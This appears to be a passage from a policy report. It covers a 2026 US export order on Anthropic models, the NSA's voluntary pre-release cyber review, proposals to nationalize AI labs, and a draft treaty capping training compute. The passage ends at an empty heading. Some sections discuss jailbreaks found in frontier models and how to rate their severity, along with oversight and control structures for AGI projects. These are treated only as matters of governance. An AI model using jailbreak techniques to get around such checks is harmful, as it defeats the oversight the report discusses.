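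The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic, not CAISI, announced that the testers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that assessment covers the old safeguards too, it weakens the case for the original order as much as it supports lifting the order.

On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks. On June 30, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He was in effect describing a licence, though no American statute requires developers to get frontier models approved.

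Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would lend staff and computing power for the tests and tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. The company presented some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of joint work, so it is hard to tell how much of it resulted from the order.

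### The executive order of June 2

Before the June order created the voluntary system, Trump was due to sign a similar one on May 21. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, recounts that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks telephoned him to argue that its 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. An even earlier draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Technology companies had asked for 14 days, and the signed version allows up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes one other significant change: the agencies must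 also consult the Commerce Secretary.

A developer can ask, while still building a model, whether the NSA will class it as a "covered frontier model". If the developer then gives the government access, the terms protect the developer's secrets. The developer and officials then together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public. The NSA's tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review on that ground.

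Choosing the partners could become the most valuable power in the system. The order contains no criteria for the choice, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. A bank outside such a group has to defend itself with weaker tools than a bank inside it. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that officials' role in the choice could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

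Large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, welcomed the order. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

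Ten days later the Commerce Department used a power of that kind without contradicting the order. The order's ban on mandatory licences limits only what officials can do under its section on model releases. A separate clause in the text published in the Federal Register preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Developers who took the order as a promise that Washington would not stop a release had overlooked that clause.

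Trump signed the companion directive, NSPM-11, on June 5. It covers the government's own use of AI and is meant to put the most advanced systems "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". Together the two directives give the NSA mixed motives, because it helps decide how cautiously a developer should release a hacking tool and has its own reasons to want one.

### The review since August

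Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that companies may decline. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House planned to meet with industry on August 4. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the document was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell how many models the government has reviewed or whether it has delayed any of them.

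CAISI, the civilian body with the most expertise in testing models, has become weaker. A November Associated Press investigation, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, found that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think closer contact with the president might bring CAISI more money and influence. Both could happen, but unless CAISI publishes its results, outsiders won't know whether the White House has interfered with them. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump wants officials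 to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that they will also review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

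As announced, the group advises and coordinates. It has no power of its own to approve or block a model, and Clayton has shown little interest in acquiring it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejects a pause in development and believes existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. But he is considering requiring developers to report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes his view that the public wants to know the government is requiring laboratories "to address any harms". Mandatory reporting would be legally binding, but it would apply after something had gone wrong. Michael's place in the group may worry Anthropic, since he wrote the memorandum that justified calling the company a supply chain risk.

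### How the two methods compare

The export order was much faster than the voluntary review. It cut off users' access to two models on the day it arrived, whereas officials needed two months to design the review and may take another 30 days to review each model. But the order had no published end date, and even Anthropic's first American partners waited 14 days to get Mythos 5 back. A day of review before release also does less damage than a day of lost access afterward, because customers have not yet built the model into their work.

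Neither the export order nor the review came with public reasons. In June, Anthropic received a letter without specifics and some evidence verbally. The review relies on classified tests, although officials can share results with developers "as appropriate". Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing detailed hacking tests could show attackers what works. But that risk does not explain why the government withholds the procedure itself, or why it has no published rules for choosing trusted partners.

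Standard tests for every model are a sounder technical basis than one report about one technique, so the review is better on this point, at least in principle. Its weakness is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside body is responsible for catching mistakes. It proposes federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. They do receive Pentagon funding, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

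The evidence from June on equal treatment is mixed. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that officials also held back OpenAI's newest model over similar cyber risks. OpenAI did not release its GPT-5.6 models widely until July. But OpenAI's launch was only delayed by some weeks, while Anthropic lost a product already in use, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could reportedly find the same flaws. Just Security noted speculation that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon explained the difference. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that getting through such a process depends at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. No public evidence proves that officials acted out of hostility, but they gave no reasons, so Anthropic's competitors cannot tell how to avoid the same order. The pre-release review applies the same threshold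 to every participant, but companies can choose not to take part.

A company has poor prospects of appeal under either method. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a developer would mostly have to argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. Court relief can also come too late to help much. In its case against the Pentagon, Anthropic won temporary protection 17 days after it sued, and the export order lasted only 18 days. Under the voluntary review there is formally nothing to appeal, because the developer may release the model anyway. Since June, though, a developer that ignores an official's objection has had to consider what Commerce might do next.

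### Delay, defenders and foreign rivals

Sacks and other opponents of review argue that it slows American companies while Chinese ones continue. The lag of open-weight models on cyber tests, 4 to 7 months, is a rough measure of the lead at stake. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and the abandoned 90-day version could have used up as much as three-quarters. The people who telephoned Trump in May therefore had a reasonable case against a 90-day review, but a much weaker one against a 30-day review.

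The harm to defenders is more immediate. Under the executive order, the government gets 30 days with a model before trusted partners can use it, so a company that maintains hospital software has to wait while officials run their tests. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks used early access to Mythos to repair their products, and that a few weeks' lead may have been all such defenders needed. Letting a few defenders start work alongside the government would avoid most of this harm, at some risk of leaks. The export order was worse for defenders because it took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to fix flaws, and it kept foreign Glasswing partners waiting after the American partners had regained access.

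The order may also have helped rivals by making American models look unreliable. A foreign bank choosing a supplier now knows that Washington can end its service overnight with a letter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* expects other countries to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. Even before the order, Simon Mattias Koser, a founder of the AI company Tzafon, told Buntz that European firms and governments would prefer a European supplier such as Mistral if AI became a matter of national security. Foreign customers can plan around a published review of known length much more easily than around a sudden ban.

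### What a release law would need

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The European Union already imposes binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models. An American law would have to turn such principles into rules on several points the June episode left open.

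- The standard. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, has suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe, as drug companies do. Since nobody can prove that a model will resist every jailbreak, a literal version would block everything. A workable test would ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already get.
- The seriousness of a jailbreak. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale with four measures: how much ability the technique adds, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score very low on the first and perhaps high on the last two, because it involved a simple request. A law would have to settle how to weigh these, and regulators should not simply adopt a scale that the companies wrote.
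- The deadline, and what happens if the government misses it. Without a default, an understaffed agency could block a model by doing nothing.
- Reasons and appeal. The developer needs the evidence in writing, and judges or a panel with security clearances need to be able to see it and rule within days.
- Protection for people who report problems. Amazon's finding led to a worldwide shutdown. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who discover a dangerous biological capability might now hesitate to tell the government.
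- Models that a release rule handles badly. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so officials would have to test it without them. A developer can also do harm with a model it uses only internally and never releases.

A bipartisan bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the American AI Security Act, would settle some of this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. It would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model. Otherwise, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations first. That would give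 the agency something close to a veto, so an independent appeal would matter far more than it does under the voluntary system. A 60-day review could also take up to half of the lead over open-weight models.

The sponsors introduced the bill on November 10, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that the next Congress will be more willing to regulate AI, since Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that would be very difficult unless Congress weakened the bill. He sees better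 prospects for narrower measures with support in both parties, such as mandatory incident reporting.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to run voluntary reviews, hire more experts and prepare tests for open-weight models now, without waiting for Congress, because neither the government nor outside testers could yet examine frontier models on a large scale. If Congress passed a statute tomorrow, there would still be too few testers, and the reviewing agency would have to either approve models it had barely examined or delay safe ones.

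## Proposals for public ownership of AI developers

The state could get enough testers by taking over the laboratories, along with the people who understand the models. Nationalization, the transfer of a company or its key assets to the state, has supporters among national security specialists, socialists and some technologists, who want it for different reasons. Their proposals range from a secret government project to the takeover of AI companies that fail. By early December 2026, no frontier developer had passed into state ownership.

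### A single secured project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay forecasting that developers may well build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before the end of the decade. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarizes his prediction that alarming demonstrations or attacks would alert the security agencies, and that the president would then consider measures that had seemed outrageous, from locking down the laboratories to nationalizing their research. Later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people in every mental task.

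Harris and Harris spent a year working out what such a project would need, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their main concern is theft. They think Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They warn that if one came close to superintelligence, China could copy what it needed, sabotage the laboratory and give the technology to its own companies to finish. They therefore want a new data centre with security built in from the start, and American operations to disrupt rival projects. Many data centre components come from China and most advanced chips from Taiwan, so a fully trusted supply chain would take years to build.

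Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, one of whom described colleagues joking that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab". Such accounts cannot show that spies have penetrated every laboratory, but there are also public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

Harris and Harris consider nationalization and contracts with the existing laboratories. In either case, the government would direct the work and taxpayers would presumably pay much of the cost. The president and officials would need a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked.

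Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make a government AGI project safer in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model or giving it wider permissions. Before each stage, the project's staff would have to show that going ahead was safe. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

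Staff would report on a model's abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever the model showed a listed dangerous ability. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence, as an example for emergency reporting. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

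The board would be the hardest part to make work. A president who had started the project to beat China would have to let experts stop it, and because of the secrecy, few outsiders could tell whether he was ignoring them. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to be ready to give up the race if they can't make the technology safe, but the government would probably choose leaders who wanted to win.

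A central project would also need a way to stop private competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary computing power for the project, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. The companies would remain privately owned but lose their main business. Whether the act allows this is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

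### Soft nationalization

The government can gain much of this control over a dangerous technology without a central project, and without buying or running the companies that develop it. Under soft nationalization, shareholders still own the developer and managers still run it, but contracts, security rules and licences give officials a say in more and more decisions. The company pays most of the cost of complying.

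Other industries offer precedents for going further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at American reactors, and a similar agency could place staff inside AI laboratories. In 2008 federal regulators took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two failing mortgage companies, and replaced their chief executives. Officials could also require approval for large training runs or for sales to particular customers.

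Some of the pressure may be informal. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each laboratory, say their bosses only want to follow its progress, and add that they hope the matter doesn't become official. The company would know that refusing might bring a formal order. Anthropic promised early access during the June export order, which makes this scenario more plausible.

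Officials can tighten or drop individual rules as the technology changes, which they could not easily do after buying a company. But Congress may never vote on the arrangement as a whole, because each step has its own legal basis. Responsibility also becomes unclear, because if an approved model causes harm, the company that built it and the officials who approved it can blame each other.

### Public shareholdings

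On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Adam Thierer, who opposes the idea in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites reports that officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Times, however, describes Anthropic as staying out of a plan for OpenAI to donate shares. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that Sam Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a government.

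If existing shareholders gave the public 5% of their holdings, the public would share in the profits of AI. But the same managers would stay in charge, and a 5% shareholder cannot stop a dangerous release. Kim describes two variations in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*. Nonvoting public shares would bring in money without control. A golden share would bring in little money but let its holder veto certain decisions. The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan.

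Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, wants the public to have both a share of AI companies' wealth and control over them. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that the stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders expected to be worth nearly $7 trillion. To give the fund half of its stock, a company could issue one new share for every existing one. This would halve existing shareholders' stakes in the company, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

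The companies' managers would stay, but a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". If those shares carried half the votes, the commission could defeat any ordinary shareholder motion but could not pass one that all other shareholders opposed. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity. This supports giving the public some of the profits but does not explain why its share should be half. He argues separately that the public needs control because it must be able to slow AI down.

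The tax would reach well beyond frontier developers. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that it covers data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics, and that companies would have to separate their other businesses from their AI work. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone 1000 a Month* (2026) notes that the bill measures gross receipts, so it also applies to companies that make no profit.

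Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to drive AI companies abroad. Data centres are hard to move, but a new company could start abroad. The tax would also apply to any company that later passed the threshold, so a founder with $190 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing the company or sell it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but without enough seats to override Trump's veto.

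### Turning failed companies into national laboratories

In August 2026, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. Their article, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, doubts that the two companies can ever make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good. Schneier and Sanders argue that the government should take over in that case because many people rely on the companies' products.

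One proposal would split each AI developer in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, funded and supervised by Congress. The computing side would become a utility, perhaps under local or regional ownership, and charge regulated fees like those for electricity or water. Executives and investors would get no special payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. The aim is to remove commercial pressure, which, according to the proposal, turned two organisations founded on safety concerns into ordinary large companies.

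Kim compares public computing with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. In the 1920s Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for government factories and a dam on the Tennessee River, and it later created the TVA to run public power there. But the government already owned the factories and dam, whereas AI companies own their data centres or rent them from one another.

Schneier and Sanders also want public models to be open and transparent. This would help citizens check a model for bias, but publishing the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos would also give criminals access to it. They regard AI that could supplant humans as fanciful, so they did not design their laboratories for the dangers that worry Harris and Harris. National laboratories do not have to pay civil service salaries, because contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories and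 most of the people who work there are not federal employees.

### What the government would have to pay

Anthropic has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, so it has a daily market price. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) puts its value at $1.62 trillion at the close on December 3. OpenAI is still private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the valuation to unnamed people who knew about the company's November funding round.

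| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole company at market value | $1.62 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $2.87 trillion |
| Shares transferred by a 50% stock tax | $810 billion | $625 billion | $1.435 trillion |
| Shares transferred by a 5% gift | $81 billion | $62.5 billion | $143.5 billion |

Buying both companies would cost about 14 times as much as the federal research and development portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. Buying just over half of each would give the government control for about half the price.

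The price would also depend heavily on the day. Anthropic's shares rose 45.8% in the five trading sessions before that close, so the company would have cost about $500 billion less a week earlier. The price also depends on which shares are counted. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports a value of $1.4 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies about 16.9 billion shares, while finanzen.at's figures imply about 13.4 billion. The larger number probably includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to but have not yet received. A buyer of the whole company would have to pay for those too. At the larger share count, Anthropic was worth about $2.04 trillion on December 3.

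The government would also take on the companies' spending commitments and losses. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, including about $70 billion within a year. A state project would need computing power anyway, but this promise would commit the government to particular suppliers. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites the broadcaster CNBC. At that rate, the government would have to cover losses of more than $40 billion a year.

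Waiting for a developer to fail, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would be much cheaper. Shareholders of a bankrupt company are paid only after its creditors, and the company can usually abandon unwanted contracts, though its suppliers can then claim damages. But the government would have to move quickly, because staff could leave and a competitor could bid for the model weights.

Under Senator Sanders's tax, the government would not have to buy its shares, but the payments he promises depend on the companies' success. He wants the fund to pay out 5% a year, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Half-stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would account for only about $72 billion of that at December prices. Since both companies reported losses in 2026, the fund would have to sell some of their shares or rely on more profitable companies to pay even the $72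 billion.

### The duty to pay compensation

Arguing against nationalization in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, Goble notes that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts normally interpret this as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. For a listed company, the share price is the natural starting point. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property, so officials could not lower the compensation by threatening to seize the company.

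A president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize them without a law authorizing it.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without paying their owners. But Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, and the remaining powers, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, do not include taking ownership. Even if Congress passed a new law, the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners.

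The stock tax is meant to avoid the problem, since a tax is not ordinarily a taking. Opponents would argue that seizing half of a small group of companies is confiscation, even if it is called a tax. They could also rely on the constitutional rule that Congress must divide "direct" taxes, except income taxes, among the states by population. A tax on property falls under that rule, and it would be absurd to divide this one by population when many of the companies are in California. In 2024 the Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress may tax wealth without dividing the tax this way.

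Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* describes the levy as a tax on an activity. This description may help the levy's supporters, because a tax on doing a certain kind of business does not need to be divided among the states, but judges would still have to decide whether the levy is in fact such a tax.

Soft nationalization is much cheaper than buying AI companies. A government usually owes no compensation when a rule reduces the value of a business, unless the loss is extreme or the rule defeats the owner's reasonable expectations. A government that wants power over AI therefore has a financial reason to regulate and pressure companies instead of buying them.

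### Arguments for and against state ownership

Harris and Harris show why laboratories need better protection, but the state can protect a company's work without owning the company. Private contractors, for example, build American nuclear submarines under strict security rules. Gathering all frontier research in one place would make it easier to guard, but a single successful spy could then take everything. Harris and Harris also write that many researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and they treat those researchers' ties to China as a risk. A project that excluded these researchers for security reasons would lose part of the talent it was meant to bring together.

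Others might leave over money. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and six other founders own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Buying them out would remove their financial reason to stay, and confiscating their shares would give them a reason to leave. Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers unhappy with civil service pay may go elsewhere. That is reasonable for a public service, but a project trying to stay ahead of China would have to work harder to keep them.

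The democratic case for public ownership is about who should have power over a technology on which whole economies may depend. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) describes the argument of economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett that a few firms could turn their economic power into political power, and that public ownership would limit this. Khanna disagrees with their conclusion and thinks their case applies only to the most capable models, not to chip makers or the thousands of companies that build applications. Public ownership would also give the power to whoever controls the executive branch. Unless Congress or an independent board could block the president's decisions, one person would control what several chief executives control now, and might even use it to seize power.

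A single owner could end the race between companies to release models first. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that fewer projects mean fewer chances of a reckless release, and that governments are usually more patient than companies. But the state would have to own or stop every American competitor. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI for $2.87 trillion would not be enough, because Google and Meta also develop AI, inside much larger businesses.

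Public ownership might also worsen the race between countries. Harris and Harris say the right project could give the United States a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage, and they want it to disrupt rivals from the start. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to speed up China's programme and attack the American one. A multinational project might be less threatening, if governments could agree on one.

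Ownership would also revive the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. Under Senator Sanders's plan, voters would share that conflict, because everyone would receive a payment that depended on the value of AI companies. If the commission delayed a dangerous model and share prices fell, it would reduce a payment that people had come to expect. A small shareholding would create a weaker form of the same conflict, and Altman's gift would give officials a reason to protect OpenAI without any control over its models.

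Thierer rejects every form of state ownership, from outright nationalization to minority shareholdings. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and customers decide which ones work. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms to support and which uses to allow, and he expects political favourites to displace better products. He also fears for free speech, because the government would own systems that millions of people use to find information. He would deal with the risks and the unequal gains through general regulation and broad-based taxes.

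Schneier and Sanders answer that public institutions produced important advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. These examples show that governments can fund research successfully, but Thierer is mainly worried about governments choosing products. His argument is strongest against the stock tax, which would reach many companies that build nothing dangerous. It is weaker for frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to compete there and mistakes can also harm people who are not customers. Khanna predicts that nationalized laboratories would produce safer but slower and less capable AI. Whether that result is acceptable depends on whether one worries more about the companies moving too fast or about China.

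### How Beijing steers private laboratories

China's leading AI laboratories, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, are formally private companies run day to day by their own managers, but the Chinese state can influence them. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Unlike the American testing programme, this is mandatory, though the rules are largely about political content. Chinese law also requires companies to let Communist Party organisations operate within them, and a 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen to support the country's intelligence work.

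The Chinese state also invests in companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2025 Z.ai took investment from funds owned by Chinese cities. These holdings are much smaller than the half that Senator Sanders wants, but Beijing does not need a majority stake to make a company follow its wishes.

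China's system is therefore close to complete soft nationalization. These laws and holdings show what the state could make a company do, but not how often officials decide which models a laboratory trains or whether it publishes the weights. Harris and Harris expect Beijing to pass stolen technology to its leading companies, which suggests that even they don't expect all Chinese development to take place inside one government project. The clearest difference from the United States is in the courts. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won part of its case, while a Chinese laboratory would have little hope of winning a similar case against the party.

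Private ownership has not been enough to make foreign governments trust AI developers. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's services from government devices, partly because they feared the Chinese government could obtain the data. Foreign customers can avoid that risk by running DeepSeek's published weights themselves. The US government would face the same distrust if it owned OpenAI or Anthropic. If it also kept the weights secret for security reasons, foreign customers could not avoid the risk by running the models themselves.

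## Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence

A government that owned every AI laboratory in its country still could not stop laboratories abroad. Several researchers have therefore proposed international arrangements to control superintelligence. The strictest proposal would ban the training that might produce it. A milder one would let development continue under inspection and deny chips to countries that refuse to take part. A third relies on rival states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

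### A ban led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to make one pursue the goals its makers intend, which may take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ban in a draft treaty of 15 articles. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to do this yet and that a failure could kill everyone. They consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. Experts disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" result from AI that outperforms people at every task.

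The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. Both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body under the council would register chips, organise inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

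The main limits apply to training. The draft measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine all the code and data.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.
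- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ operations would be illegal.

The cap of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much computation to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train larger successors. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they chose a cautious limit on computation.

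To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their property and could keep running existing models. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and would update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy them.

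These limits would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. The institute estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, which is a small enough number to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might have a useful idea.

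A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved the request, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is partly based, lets such an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its governing council vote against it. A refusal would at least serve as a warning, and both governments would still have spies and satellites.

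The council could respond to a violation by increasing monitoring, confiscating hardware or imposing sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, including those of a country outside the treaty, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

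This threat is credible against a small country. It is much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and might not accept an attack on their data centres as lawful enforcement. Either country might also expel the inspectors and far exceed the cap before other governments agreed on a response. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days. Destroying all the chips and the factories that make them would give other governments far more time to respond, perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because people would lose the AI they already use.

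### How long a hidden cluster would need

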